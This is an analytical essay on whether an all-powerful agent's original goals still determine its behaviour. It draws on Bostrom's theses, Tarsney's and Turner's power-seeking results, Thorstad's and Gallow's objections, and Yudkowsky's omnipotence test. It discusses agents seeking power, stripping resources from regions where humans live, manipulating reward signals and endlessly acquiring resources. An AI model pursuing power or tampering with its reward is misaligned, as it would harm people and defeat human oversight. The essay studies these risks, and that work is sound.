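# Do an agent's original goals still matter once it has unlimited power?

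## The argument and the terms needed to judge it

In decision theory and the study of artificial intelligence (AI), an agent is anything that has goals and beliefs and acts in whatever way it believes will best achieve those goals. Writers in both fields sometimes imagine an agent with unlimited power, able to bring about anything. Some people argue that such an agent has outgrown the goals it started with, so we can learn nothing from those goals about what it finally does. If they are right, a very powerful agent's original goals make little difference, when they would otherwise be among the most important facts about it.

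On 15 December 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and its risks, posed a version of the problem that doesn't involve a machine. Robin Hanson, an economist with whom he shared a blog, had accused him of trying to take over the world. Yudkowsky responded by asking what you would do if somebody walked up to you and granted you unlimited power.

Most of the usual justifications no longer apply. You don't need to crush your enemies, because they cannot hurt you, or watch people in case they rebel. You cannot say that you wanted to help but lacked the means. Nor can you say that a law protecting everyone must also protect one deranged man's freedom to harm himself, because you wield your power with complete precision and could make an exception for him. Yudkowsky also removes the limits set by the laws of physics, leaving only the restriction to finite numbers. Doing nothing is also a choice,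 because someone who could cure every sick person and does not has chosen to leave them sick.

Asking what someone would do with unlimited power should expose what they value, because what people normally do depends on both what they want and what they can get. A nurse who works nights may like the quiet or may need the money, and we can't tell which by watching her go to work. With unlimited power she would no longer need the money, so if she still turned up for the night shift, we would learn something about her. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Visualizing Eutopia*, wrote a day later that he had asked Hanson the question to reveal something of Hanson's character. Hanson had replied that he would be very careful and would ask for advice, which Yudkowsky thought sensible but also a way of not answering. A commenter on the original essay claimed that unlimited power "would bring with it morality", whatever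 standards its holder had before, which would make the whole exercise pointless.

### Goals, power and Bostrom's two theses

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps with something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gives the example of filling in a tax return. Hardly anyone wants to do this for its own sake, but people do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with things they care about. An agent's prior goals are the final goals it had before it gained its power.

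"Want" does not imply feeling here. Bostrom warns against attributing human motives to artificial minds, and he deliberately uses strange examples of final goals, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay or calculating the decimals of pi indefinitely.

Decision theorists represent an agent's final goals as a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) makes the standard assumption that an agent chooses the course of action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is. He points out that this assumption restricts how an agent pursues its goals but not what those goals are. The agent could rank outcomes in any way, including by paperclips alone.

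"Unlimited power" can be understood as what Tarsney calls absolute power, the ability to bring about any possible outcome with certainty. He defines near-absolute power as the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. He treats absolute power as an idealisation that is very unlikely in practice and arguably impossible. A commenter in *Seq Rerun Not Taking Over the World*, a later discussion thread on Yudkowsky's essay, objected that nobody can wield omnipotence effectively without omniscience. That objection does not apply to Tarsney's definition, because an agent that misjudged the effects of its own acts would not be bringing outcomes about with certainty. The definition also covers only possible outcomes. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on a reference site about AI safety, mentions the goal of making the number of apples on a table even and odd at once,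 which no amount of power could achieve.

Two of Bostrom's theses come up often in arguments about powerful agents. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain due on a future Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational, but he could still plan impeccably, which is all the thesis requires. Bostrom adds some caveats, such as that a very dim system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

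Arbital contrasts the orthogonality thesis with what it calls "inevitablist" views, for example that any AI built to make paperclips would reflect on that goal, reject it as stupid and come to value all sapient life. The thesis is relevant to the argument from unlimited power but does not refute it. Orthogonality concerns intelligence, so somebody could grant that a brilliant agent may want paperclips and still insist that an all-powerful one would have no reason to keep wanting them. The thesis is also only about which agents are possible, which leaves open what agents tend to become.

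Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar means. Bostrom's list includes staying in existence, protecting one's final goals from alteration, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Tarsney suggests that most of these are forms of power. He reports that two other philosophers, Gallow and Thorstad, doubt the case for power as a convergent goal, but he concludes that it contains at least an element of truth. The sand-counter and the pi-calculator might therefore behave alike for a long time, since both could use energy and computers. *Paperclip maximizer*, a short reference entry, describes an agent that keeps raising its own intelligence only because greater intelligence lets it make more paperclips.

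An agent with absolute power needs no money or allies and has no further power to seek, so the sceptical argument is right that many of its instrumental goals would lose their point. But an agent has instrumental goals for the sake of its final goals, and those still matter when the means become unnecessary. The sceptical argument probably owes some of its appeal to the fact that instrumental goals account for most of what we see agents doing from day to day, so an agent without them can seem to have no goals left.

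### The argument step by step

People who make the argument seldom spell out its steps. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Every goal is trivial for this agent, because it can bring about any possible outcome with certainty.
2. A goal that is trivial to achieve does not guide what an agent does.
3. So none of this agent's goals guides what it does, and that includes the goals it had before it gained its power.
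4. So its prior goals are irrelevant.

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition. It is harder to apply to a goal with no highest outcome, such as having as many paperclips as possible when there is no largest number. Any particular number is trivial to reach, but it is odd to call the goal itself trivial when no agent could ever finish it.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which ordinary life seems to support. Someone who comes into a fortune stops worrying about the price of groceries, and eating well no longer takes her any attention or effort. But she still comes home with the food she likes, and what she buys reflects her tastes better than it did when she had to buy what was cheap.

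A numerical example makes the slip easier to see. Suppose an agent can build a library or a garden but not both, and it values the library at 10 and the garden at 6. The effort of building, measured in the same units, subtracts 7 from the library's value and 1 from the garden's. That leaves 3 for the library and 5 for the garden, so the agent builds the garden. An observer who knew only what the agent valued would have wrongly predicted the library. If the agent had unlimited power, building would take no effort, so it would build the library and the observer would be right. Its choice would then depend only on its goals, because effort would no longer affect it.

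So a goal that is easy to achieve can still matter to the agent's choice. Joe Teicher unintentionally illustrated this in a comment on *Visualizing Eutopia*. He thought the answer to Yudkowsky's question was simply to search through all possible actions and "pick the one with the consequences that you like the most". The search would be trivial for an agent with absolute power, but "like the most" refers to the agent's utility function, and without one the agent would have no basis for picking an action.

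The library example depends on the agent preferring one building to the other. If it had valued both at 10, its goals would not have determined which to build once the costs were gone. So we can reject premise 2 as a general rule and still accept that some goals may settle less than one might expect.

### What "irrelevant" could mean

The conclusion in step 4 is vague, and it covers at least three claims that need different evidence.

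The indifference claim is that once an agent has unlimited power, its original goals no longer determine which outcome it brings about. This would require that the goals not single out one best outcome among all those the agent can now reach. They fail completely to do so if the agent values every outcome equally, but such goals would have determined nothing when the agent was weak either, so power would not be the cause. They fail partially if several outcomes tie for best, and a goal can rule out nearly every outcome while still leaving many details open. A goal for which no outcome is best raises a separate difficulty. Whether the indifference claim holds, and to what extent, therefore depends on the kind of goal.

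The idleness claim is that the agent has nothing left to do and no reason to act. But being able to achieve a goal is different from having achieved it, and an agent that can make paperclips at will has no paperclips until it makes some. The claim is true only if the world already matches the agent's goal, or is about to without help, and will stay that way without upkeep. The agent must also have nothing to gain by checking or guarding the result. Even then, Yudkowsky's point about doing nothing applies. An agent that could change everything but does nothing has chosen to let things carry on as they are, possibly because its prior goals rank that outcome highest. Idleness alone therefore would not make those goals irrelevant.

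The replacement claim is that an agent with unlimited power ends up with goals other than its prior ones. This does not follow from steps 1 to 3, because a goal being easy to reach is no reason to swap it for another. The claim needs some further mechanism. If the agent decides to change its goals, it presumably bases that decision on the goals it has at the time, so the prior goals still influence the outcome. If the change is goal drift, meaning a change the agent did not decide on, we need to explain why an agent able to prevent anything did not prevent that.

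Both sides of the 2008 exchange made versions of the replacement claim. In *Visualizing Eutopia*, Yudkowsky admits that he once believed superintelligences would inevitably do what was right. A commenter there, Dagon, thought the question misconceived because with so much power "I would no longer be me", and put the chance that this is true of all humans at 95% or more. Dagon's only support for this figure is the thought that greater powers of prediction and reflection would transform a person's expectations and desires. *What I Think, If Not Why* (Yudkowsky, 2008) forecasts that a carelessly built AI might change its values by accident while it improves itself, but that its values will freeze for good once it is clever enough to guarantee the effects of its own changes. The post explicitly lists positions without justifying them, so it cannot settle the question either. It places the risk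 of replacement before the agent reaches great power, whereas Dagon expects the power itself to cause the change.

These claims do not support one another, though people easily switch between them in conversation. An agent pursuing new goals is not idle. If the new goals guide it, then goals that are trivial to achieve can guide an agent, which contradicts premise 2. Anyone who defends the replacement claim therefore has to give up premise 2, which made the argument attractive.

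### Three agents to test it on

The claims are easier to check against particular agents with simple goals.

The million-paperclip agent wants exactly one million paperclips. Its utility function can simply assign 1 to any outcome with exactly that many and 0 to every other. This is a finished goal, one that an agent can completely meet. Bostrom describes a similar agent that wants 32 paperclips, and *Superintelligence 12*, a set of reading notes on his later book, describes one that wants ten.

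The paperclip maximiser is an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips. Its goal is open-ended, meaning that more is always better. Tarsney calls the maximiser a stock example of an agent with arbitrary and potentially dangerous final goals, and traces it to a 2003 paper by Bostrom.

The reward agent's goal is to get the highest possible reward signal, which is the score a learning system receives for its behaviour. Designers normally intend this score to measure something else, such as how well the system does a job. *Superintelligence 12* describes the risk that such an agent will manipulate the signal directly and leave the job undone. If the agent is built so that its signal has a maximum value, it can finish its goal by reaching that value. If the signal can always go higher, its goal is open-ended, like the maximiser's.

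The indifference claim is the natural one to test first, because judging it requires only the agent's utility function and the outcomes it can reach. The idleness claim first comes up with the million-paperclip agent, because that agent can finish its task. The maximiser is then a harder test of both claims, and so is power that is vast but finite. The replacement claim has to come last because it depends on how an agent's goals might change, whether by its own decision, by some pull towards common values or by accident on the way to power, and we can't judge that from a fixed utility function.

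## How an agent chooses when every outcome is available

To test the general form of the indifference claim, we need to compare what the same agent does with a little power and with unlimited power. Tarsney developed a framework to study whether agents whose goals we don't know would tend to seek power, so he defined power without reference to what anyone wants. This lets us hold an agent's goals fixed and change only its power.

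### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney starts with a decision tree, a branching diagram of everything that could happen from the point where an agent begins to choose. The agent chooses the branch at some forks, and at the others the branch is random, with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in an outcome. A strategy specifies what the agent would do at each fork where it chooses, which can include tossing a coin. Together, the tree and a strategy determine how likely each outcome is, and Tarsney calls this list of probabilities a lottery.

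Suppose a traveller can take a train to Bath or accept a lift from a driver who is equally likely to be going to Bristol or Cardiff. If she tosses a coin to decide between them, she ends up in Bath with probability 1/2 and in each of the other cities with probability 1/4. No strategy gets her to Cardiff for certain. Tarsney writes L(t) for the set of all lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that an agent can obtain from a tree t. An agent has more power when this set is larger.

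We can draw every lottery over three outcomes as a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty of one outcome, and the centre for equal chances of all three. The traveller's lotteries form only a line, from the Bath corner to the midpoint of the opposite side. If she had a car, she could reach all three corners, and by rolling dice she could reach every point between them. L(t) would then be the whole triangle, and she would have absolute power over which city she ends up in.

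Nothing so far depends on where she wants to go. Her goals enter through her utility function u. If a lottery l gives the outcomes o₁ to oₙ the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its expected utility is

u(l) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ).

The agent values each position in the tree as much as the best lottery available from it, so she chooses between two positions by comparing their best lotteries.

### What we can predict without knowing the goal

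To represent an observer who knows nothing about an agent's goals, Tarsney imagines drawing the agent's utility function at random. The draw favours no outcome over another and could produce any utility function, though almost certainly not one in which every outcome has equal value. He calls an agent with this randomly drawn function a random agent, and assumes that it picks at random when its options tie.

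Suppose position A offers every lottery that position B offers and at least one more. A random agent is then more likely to choose A than B (Proposition 1). It cannot do worse at A, because every lottery at B is also available there. Some agents have utility functions for which only A offers the best lottery, so they choose A. The rest are indifferent and choose A half the time. Tarsney uses this to explain why survival is useful for so many goals. A destroyed agent gets whatever lottery results from doing nothing, but it could have had roughly the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing.

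Proposition 2 covers a more favourable case, in which L(B) lies in the interior of L(A). A random agent then chooses A with probability 1. At A, it can improve on any lottery it would have picked at B by shifting a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. It would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get from B to A.

Proposition 5 limits what we can infer from this. In many pairs of positions, each offers lotteries that the other lacks, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can cover all such pairs and still show which position a random agent is more likely to choose. In a ten-outcome version of the example in his proof, an agent at position A may eliminate one outcome, which leaves the other nine with a probability of 1/9 each. At position B it may instead raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4, which leaves the other nine with 1/12 each.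 Which position gives an agent more useful power depends on its goals. An agent that is easy to please, valuing nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0, gets an expected utility of 1 at A and 11/12 at B. An agent that is hard to please, valuing one outcome at 1 and nine at 0, gets 1/9 at A and 1/4 at B.

Absolute power avoids this problem because it includes every lottery available from any other position. Both the easily pleased agent and the demanding one could get a utility of 1 for certain. Tarsney concludes that no expected-utility maximiser would rank any position above absolute power, and that many would make large sacrifices or take large risks to get it. His results are therefore more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a real chance of absolute power than of agents in a crowded world, where even the most powerful have no hope of coming close to it.

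### The best outcome, for certain

Tarsney's propositions mostly concern what agents do to get power, but the same framework gives a short answer to the indifference claim, which is about what an agent does once it has power.

Let M be the highest utility that the agent assigns to any outcome. An average cannot exceed the largest number that goes into it, so no lottery has an expected utility above M. A lottery is worth exactly M only if it gives all its probability to outcomes with utility M. An agent with absolute power can obtain such a lottery, so it chooses one. If one outcome ranks above all the others, the agent brings about that outcome. (If several tie for first place, the agent's goals limit it to those, a case that matters a lot for goals that an agent can completely meet.)

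An agent with limited power bases its choices partly on which outcomes it can reach and at what risk. But two agents with absolute power over the same outcomes have the same lotteries available, so if they bring about different outcomes, the difference must come from their utility functions. We can see this by giving the three example agents a choice between four outcomes.

| Outcome | Paperclips | Reward signal |
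|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000,000 | 3 |
| B | 5,000,000 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 |
| D | 20,000 | 1 |

With absolute power, the million-paperclip agent brings about A, the maximiser brings about B, and the reward agent brings about C. If D were the only outcome within reach, all three would end up with D, and the results would not show us which goal each agent had. Each prefers some other outcome to D, so in that situation all three would take absolute power if offered it.

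Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* reaches nearly the same result, although he criticizes the idea that most agents would seek power. He imagines an agent called Sia who, for every possible world, has an act that she knows would bring it about. She also has one act with uncertain effects. Unless she desires all worlds equally, her most rational choice is to bring about one of those she desires most. Whatever she desires, the uncertain act is never better than all the certain ones.

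Absolute power makes some features of a utility function irrelevant. An agent choosing under risk has to consider how much better one outcome is than another, but an agent with absolute power only needs to know which is best. In the earlier choice between a library worth 10 and a garden worth 6, it would still build the library if the garden were worth 9 or minus 100. The indifference claim is therefore partly right, because the agent's rankings below first place no longer affect what happens. But absolute power gives goals more influence at the top of the ranking. If the garden were worth 9.99, the difference of 0.01 would be enough to decide which one the agent builds.

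An agent can have absolute power over something trivial. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept whatever toppings any one of them proposed. Each friend has absolute power over the order, but it still matters what the person who speaks up likes to eat.

### Ten outcomes, with and without knowing the goal

Agents with different goals can still behave very similarly while they are acquiring power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent must choose between outcome 1 for certain and absolute power over all ten. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals can model the utility of each outcome as an independent draw from the same continuous distribution, which makes an exact tie practically impossible.

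Absolute power includes the ability to bring about outcome 1, so the agent loses nothing by taking power. It strictly prefers power if it values any of the other nine outcomes more than outcome 1. Each of the ten is equally likely to be its favourite, so this happens with probability 9/10. Otherwise outcome 1 is its favourite, and it can have that either way. If it then tosses a coin, it takes power in half of those cases, which brings the total probability to 9/10 + 1/20, or 95%. This is an instance of Proposition 1. Proposition 2, which would give 100%, does not apply because certainty of outcome 1 is a corner of the set of lotteries, not an interior point.

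Suppose the observer has to predict which outcome the agent will bring about. Before he sees the agent's choice, he should give each outcome a probability of 10%. If he sees the agent take absolute power, he should lower outcome 1 to 1/19, about 5%, because half of the agents that favour outcome 1 would have accepted it straight away. He should raise each of the others to 2/19, about 11%. He therefore learns almost nothing about what the agent will do with absolute power from seeing the agent take it.

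In this example, knowing the agent's utility function would make an observer only slightly better at predicting whether it takes power. He would be certain that it does in nine cases out of ten, and in the tenth he would have to guess the result of a coin flip. But he could predict the final outcome with certainty, including what the agent would do once it had power.

Seeking power carries no risk in the example, and an agent's goals matter more to its first choice when the attempt could fail. Tarsney does not calculate how often a random agent would then seek power, but we can with some further assumptions. Suppose utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and failure leads to an eleventh outcome worth 0 to every agent. If an attempt succeeds with probability q, the agent will try only if q times the utility of the best of the other nine outcomes exceeds the utility of outcome 1. The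 best of nine such utilities is 0.9 on average, so the probability that the agent tries is 0.9q. With a 90% chance of success, 81% of random agents would try. With a 50% chance, 45% would, and those that value outcome 1 highly would mostly stay where they are. Any agent that succeeds still brings about its favourite outcome.

### Power-seeking theorems

Other researchers have proved theorems about how agents with unknown goals treat power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies agents that move between states of an environment and receive a reward in each. The reward function, which lists these rewards, serves as the agent's utility function. In one environment, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right with more places to stay, or shut down permanently. For any reward function, avoiding shutdown is optimal under at least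 half of the ways of reassigning its rewards to different states.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, raises the proportion to at least three-quarters for a toy environment of this kind. They show that the tendency is stronger in environments with more symmetries, meaning roughly more sets of options that are interchangeable apart from their rewards. They suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying immediately optimal for Pac-Man. The same kind of counting gives the 9/10 in the ten-outcome example, and would give 99/100 with a hundred outcomes.

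*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, models the universe as a set of separate regions. The agent assigns a utility to the state of each region and adds them up. At each step it can invest resources in regions and extract resources from them. If it is indifferent to a region, it will extract resources from it whenever doing so takes few resources and the ones it gains are useful elsewhere. It will do the same to a region it cares about if the gain elsewhere outweighs its concern. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with which both researchers were affiliated, concludes in *New paper* (2015) that powerful agents will not leave humans alone unless the agents' utility functions place value on the regions where humans live.

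Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with a universe made of bits. The agent values unspent bits, more in some regions than in others. It can burn an unspent bit to gain one unit of energy, and use one unit to restore a spent bit somewhere else. Suppose an unspent bit is worth 1 in the region where humans live and 3 in another. Each time the agent burns a bit in the human region and restores one in the other, it loses 1 and gains 3, so it strips the human region of unspent bits. If we swap the values, it moves energy into the human region instead.

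An agent with absolute power would behave differently in this universe even if its goals stayed the same. It would not need energy, so it would have no reason to burn a bit that it valued. If a universe made entirely of unspent bits is a possible outcome, the agent would bring that about whether the human region had weight 1 or 3. Without absolute power, it strips the region only because energy is scarce. So although an agent's goals determine what it does with absolute power, we cannot always discover those goals by assuming that it will keep doing what it did before.

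### Which objections affect the result

Thorstad and Gallow have criticised power-seeking theorems, mostly because other writers use them to argue that advanced AI would permanently take power from humanity. Thorstad's main complaint in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) is that people treat claims of different strength as interchangeable.

- Goal Realization is the claim that some things, such as power, would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
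- Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they would pursue them so far that success would disempower humanity permanently and catastrophically.

Thorstad agrees that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Gallow similarly says that being a billionaire might help him but that he is not at all likely to try to become one. These examples are good reasons not to infer that an agent will seek power just because power would be useful to it. They do not affect the conclusion about an agent that already has absolute power, because that agent no longer has to decide whether to pursue it. Both philosophers also explain people's actions by their values, and the indifference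 claim denies that connection.

Another of Thorstad's objections does affect the ten-outcome example. He asks us to imagine replacing the single shutdown state in Turner and colleagues' environment with a large network of states called Dreamland, which the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If we accept this, we have an easy way to make such agents harmless. We could reply that the states in Dreamland are all much the same and that a sophisticated agent would value them similarly, but then we could no longer draw conclusions from counting states.

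The same problem arises if outcomes 2 to 10 differ only in how many sheep the agent counts, and the agent does not care about the number, so it has only two outcomes to compare. The probability that it strictly prefers power then falls from 9/10 to 1/2, and the probability that it takes power falls from 95% to 75%. These figures depend on how we divide up the possibilities, so we should not treat them as estimates for any real agent. The agent would still bring about an outcome it ranks highest, however we divided the possibilities.

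Thorstad also objects to treating an agent's goals as a random draw. He describes choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at minus 100. We could swap the two numbers, but that doesn't show he could easily have turned out to prefer robbery. He writes of another agent that "this agent maximizes her values and not involutions thereof", where an involution is a swap of this kind. This counts against using 95% as a forecast, since the figure reflects an observer's ignorance rather than the process that gave the agent its goals. But Thorstad assumes that an agent's actual values determine what it does, so his objection supports the main result.

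An earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), adds that these theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design an agent. In the universe of bits, for example, the designers could give the human region a large weight. This is a good objection to the claim that the theorems show disaster is likely. It works only if a powerful agent's goals make a difference, because otherwise the designers' choice of weights wouldn't matter. Thorstad also objects that the models describe agents clever enough to defeat humanity yet unable to respond to moral reasons. That objection is about which goals powerful agents would have and whether they would come to agree on them.

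Gallow finds two biases that partly support the example. He considers a game in which an agent sees one prize each day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If her desires are random and there are ten prizes, the first is her favourite with probability 1/10, so she waits with probability 9/10. He therefore accepts that agents with random desires are biased towards choices that lead to more choices. He denies that this amounts to a bias towards survival, because playing Russian roulette also leads to more choices if every survivor is offered another round. The second bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. In an online comment on a draft of the paper, he says he does not know which bias would prevail when seeking power leads to more choices but also makes the results less predictable. With absolute power this conflict disappears, because the agent can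 bring about any outcome with certainty.

Gallow also argues that descriptions of outcomes should include how they came about. Getting outcome 1 by accepting it would then differ from getting it by taking power, and an agent that dislikes power might prefer the former. The example now has eleven outcomes, one without power and ten with it. If we draw their utilities independently, the agent takes power with probability 10/11, or about 91%, and ties no longer occur. Strictly speaking, the agent can no longer have absolute power, because once it takes power it can't get outcome 1 without having done so. Tarsney gives such fine distinctions between outcomes as one reason why absolute power is arguably impossible. An agent that took power would still choose its favourite of the ten remaining outcomes.

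### What the result assumes

The argument requires a finite number of outcomes, which guarantees that at least one of them has the highest utility. If there is no limit to the number of paperclips, the paperclip maximiser may have no best outcome, and then the argument does not apply to it. The argument also requires the agent's utility function to stay the same, which contradicts the replacement claim.

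Tarsney assumes that agents maximise expected utility. Some people argue that any agent under enough pressure to perform well would end up doing so, since otherwise others could exploit it, but he is sceptical. Absolute power makes the assumption less demanding, because decision theorists disagree mostly about how to deal with risk, and an agent that can have its favourite outcome for certain faces none. A very cautious agent and a reckless one would choose the same outcome if they had the same favourite. The argument still requires an agent that can compare all the outcomes and that picks the best. An agent that follows a rule such as "never lie", whatever the consequences, might refuse to bring about its favourite outcome if that required a lie, so we would need to know its rules as well as its ranking. An agent that ignored its own preferences altogether would also be an exception, although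 it would have ignored them before it gained power too.

### The omnipotence test

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, asks an AI's designers to suppose that it suddenly knew every fact and could directly bring about any outcome. If it would then do something terrible, only its ignorance or weakness has been keeping people safe, and he thinks the designers should treat this as a bug. He compares them to NASA engineers who discover that a particular alignment of four planets would make a rocket's engines explode. The engineers would fix the program even if they expected no such alignment for a hundred years, because the failure reveals a more general fault.

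In Tarsney's terms, the test is to enlarge L(t) to include every lottery and consider what the agent would choose. An agent that maximises utility would choose its favourite outcome, so the question is whether that outcome is harmful. If the indifference claim were true, the test would be useless, because knowing the agent's goals would not help its designers predict its choice.

An AI can pass the test without using unlimited power well. Yudkowsky suggests building it to notice when it has gained a new ability and to pause until a programmer approves. He prefers this to having programmers watch it and press a pause button, which works only if the AI never gains power faster than they can react. He also suggests letting it act only on kinds of plan that its users have approved. Its power might then grow enormously without expanding the list of plans it would consider. Such an AI would not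 choose from every outcome it could reach, so its choices would depend on the approved list as well as its goals. He regards physical precautions, such as keeping the computer in a cage that blocks radio signals, as a second line of defence.

In the comments under Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, a copy of the same entry, a reader objects that an AI may consist of many interacting parts. He would like the whole to remain safe if one part became omniscient and the others did not, but he considers this very ambitious. He doesn't expect large differences in power to arise without the other systems noticing, and he thinks designers can say fairly precisely how large a difference would be safe. The reply is that the AI should detect when one part gets too far ahead of another, and then limit that part or shut down safely. A further comment points out that the reader had called the scenario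 unlikely rather than safe.

This objection is reasonable if designers have to decide how much effort to spend on a remote possibility. But it gives no reason to think an omnipotent part of the system would behave the same way whatever its goals were. If its goals made no difference to its behavior, neither the objection nor the reply would make much sense.

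## Goals that can be completely met

The indifference claim is most plausible for the million-paperclip agent. With absolute power, this agent can be certain of getting its maximum utility of 1. A great many outcomes have that utility, because the agent cares only about the number of paperclips.

Suppose the world could contain any number of paperclips from 0 to 1,999,999, and that there are 1,000 ways of arranging everything else. Of these two billion possible outcomes, the agent's goal rules out all but the 1,000 with the right number of paperclips. You could work out from the agent's utility function exactly how many paperclips there would be, but not whether the local library would still be standing, which most people would care about more. How much the goal determines therefore depends on which feature of the outcome you ask about.

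A weak agent with the same goal would be just as indifferent to libraries, but its behaviour would be easier to predict, because its chance of success would depend on where it got its steel. Suppose it had a 97% chance of success if it bought steel from a mill, and a 95% chance if it pulled down the library for the girders. It would buy from the mill, and we could predict that the library would survive. With absolute power, either plan would be certain to succeed, so the goal would no longer favour the mill. The indifference claim is correct to the extent that a weak agent's goal and circumstances together determine more of what it does than the goal alone does once the agent has absolute power.

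The reward agent is in a similar position if its signal has a maximum value. It is indifferent between all futures in which the signal stays at that maximum, no matter what it has to do to keep it there.

### Choosing between tied outcomes

The agent still has to do something, even if its main goal does not favour any of the remaining options.

The agent may also have a second, much weaker goal. Suppose a standing library adds one millionth to its utility. While the agent was weak, it would have demolished the library for any plan that raised its chance of success by more than about one in a million, so this preference would hardly ever have affected its behaviour. With absolute power it can have both the paperclips and the library, so the library always survives. A faint concern for bystanders would have the same effect, although it is less reassuring in an agent whose power is finite. Predicting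 the agent would now require knowing about prior goals that had never shown in its behaviour, which is an odd result for an argument that prior goals become irrelevant.

If there is no weaker goal, the choice may depend on how the agent's program breaks ties. For example, a program might go through the options in order and store the best one so far. It will end up with the first of the tied options if it replaces the stored option only with a strictly better one, and with the last if it also replaces it with an equally good one. A programmer could easily choose between these rules without thinking about it. The program might also pick at random, as Tarsney assumes his random agents do.

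An agent that learned its behaviour through practice may carry on as before. It might keep buying steel from the same mill even though this no longer has any advantage. Its behaviour would then still reflect its old goals, because it formed the habit while pursuing them.

An agent whose goal is to have exactly a million paperclips has a reason to act while there are none, however easy the job is, because doing nothing has a utility of 0. Once it has exactly a million and is certain that the number will stay right, it has no reason to act, as the idleness claim requires. But it has no reason to keep still either, since any action that leaves the number alone is as good as doing nothing. Many people would expect the agent to do nothing at this point, but it would favour inaction only if it cared a little about saving effort or if its designers had made inaction the default, and neither follows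 from having unlimited power.

If the goal covers the future as well as the present, the agent could have to keep working forever, even though it has already reached a million paperclips. It has to respond whenever a stationery company makes another one. It could close the company, persuade it to make something else, or melt down one old paperclip for every new one. All of these would keep the total at a million, so they also satisfy the goal equally well.

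### One chance in a million

The agent can stop, even in principle, only if it is completely certain that it has met its goal. Suppose it has near-absolute power and has made its paperclips, but there is a one in a million chance that it has miscounted, so its expected utility is 0.999999. It can check its work without using any resources, and each check halves the chance of an error by finding and correcting half of the errors it might have made. After n checks, that chance is 1/1,000,000 divided by 2ⁿ, which never reaches zero.

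| Checks so far | Remaining doubt | Gain in expected utility from one more check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 | about 1 in a billion | 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20 | about 1 in a trillion | 4.8 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 40 | about 1 in a quintillion | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

All the checks the agent could make would together add only one millionth to its expected utility. Most people would stop long before the tenth check. But an expected-utility maximiser always prefers another check to stopping, because it gives up nothing by checking and slightly improves its chances.

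Bostrom argues in a footnote that an agent that wants 32 paperclips could keep working after it has built them. It could use spare resources to check that the paperclips meet the specifications and to correct any that do not. It could then test them again and again, acquiring more resources to do so, for as long as no other action had a higher expected utility. *Superintelligence 12* lists the problem under "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI redirects most resources to infrastructure at our expense. In his later book, Bostrom applies the argument to an agent that wants exactly one million paperclips. Such an agent can never quite rule out that it hallucinated making them, or that its memories are false.

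The agent has to be able to act on what it finds. Bostrom notes elsewhere in the same paper that, in standard models, information has no value if you know it will never affect your decisions. If the agent couldn't replace a faulty paperclip, it would have no reason to look for one.

Bostrom also describes an agent that cares only about a small region of space, such as its home planet. It could still use resources from the rest of the universe to build computers that work out better uses for its own region, and to build defences around it. If its probes could replicate themselves, it would need only one successful launch. Getting further resources would take less and less effort, so it might go on adding safeguards indefinitely, even if each one helped less than the last.

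Absolute power therefore differs sharply from near-absolute power. Stopping and continuing are equally good if the agent has no doubt at all, but even a doubt of one in a quintillion makes continuing strictly better. The doubt would also make the agent care whether the library stayed up, if the library's steel could go into a better counting machine. The indifference and idleness claims are both most plausible with absolute power, and they lose much of that support as soon as any doubt is left.

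### What stops the checking

Even a tiny cost per check would make the agent stop checking. If each check cost a hundred-millionth of a unit of utility, the agent would stop after six, because the seventh would be worth slightly less than it cost. That would leave a doubt of one in 64 million. The agent would also stop after about six checks if each carried a one in a hundred million chance of spoiling the result beyond repair.

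A competing goal can also give the agent a reason to stop checking. Suppose the agent also likes calculating digits of pi, and in the time a check takes it could calculate digits worth a hundred-millionth of a unit. After six checks it would work on pi instead. Probably because they have other things to do, people likewise don't spend their lives checking that they locked the front door.

But an agent with enough power might not have to choose between its goals. If it had plenty of resources to check the paperclips and calculate pi at the same time, the second goal would not interrupt the first. Competing goals restrain weak agents more than strong ones, so an agent that stopped checking when it was weak might keep checking when it was powerful.

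Designers could instead give the goal a deadline. If only the number of paperclips at noon tomorrow counted, the agent would gain nothing by checking after noon, because it could no longer change that number. Before noon, it would still have a reason to use everything it could get. After noon, all its options would serve the goal equally well, and its designers would again have to work out what it would do.

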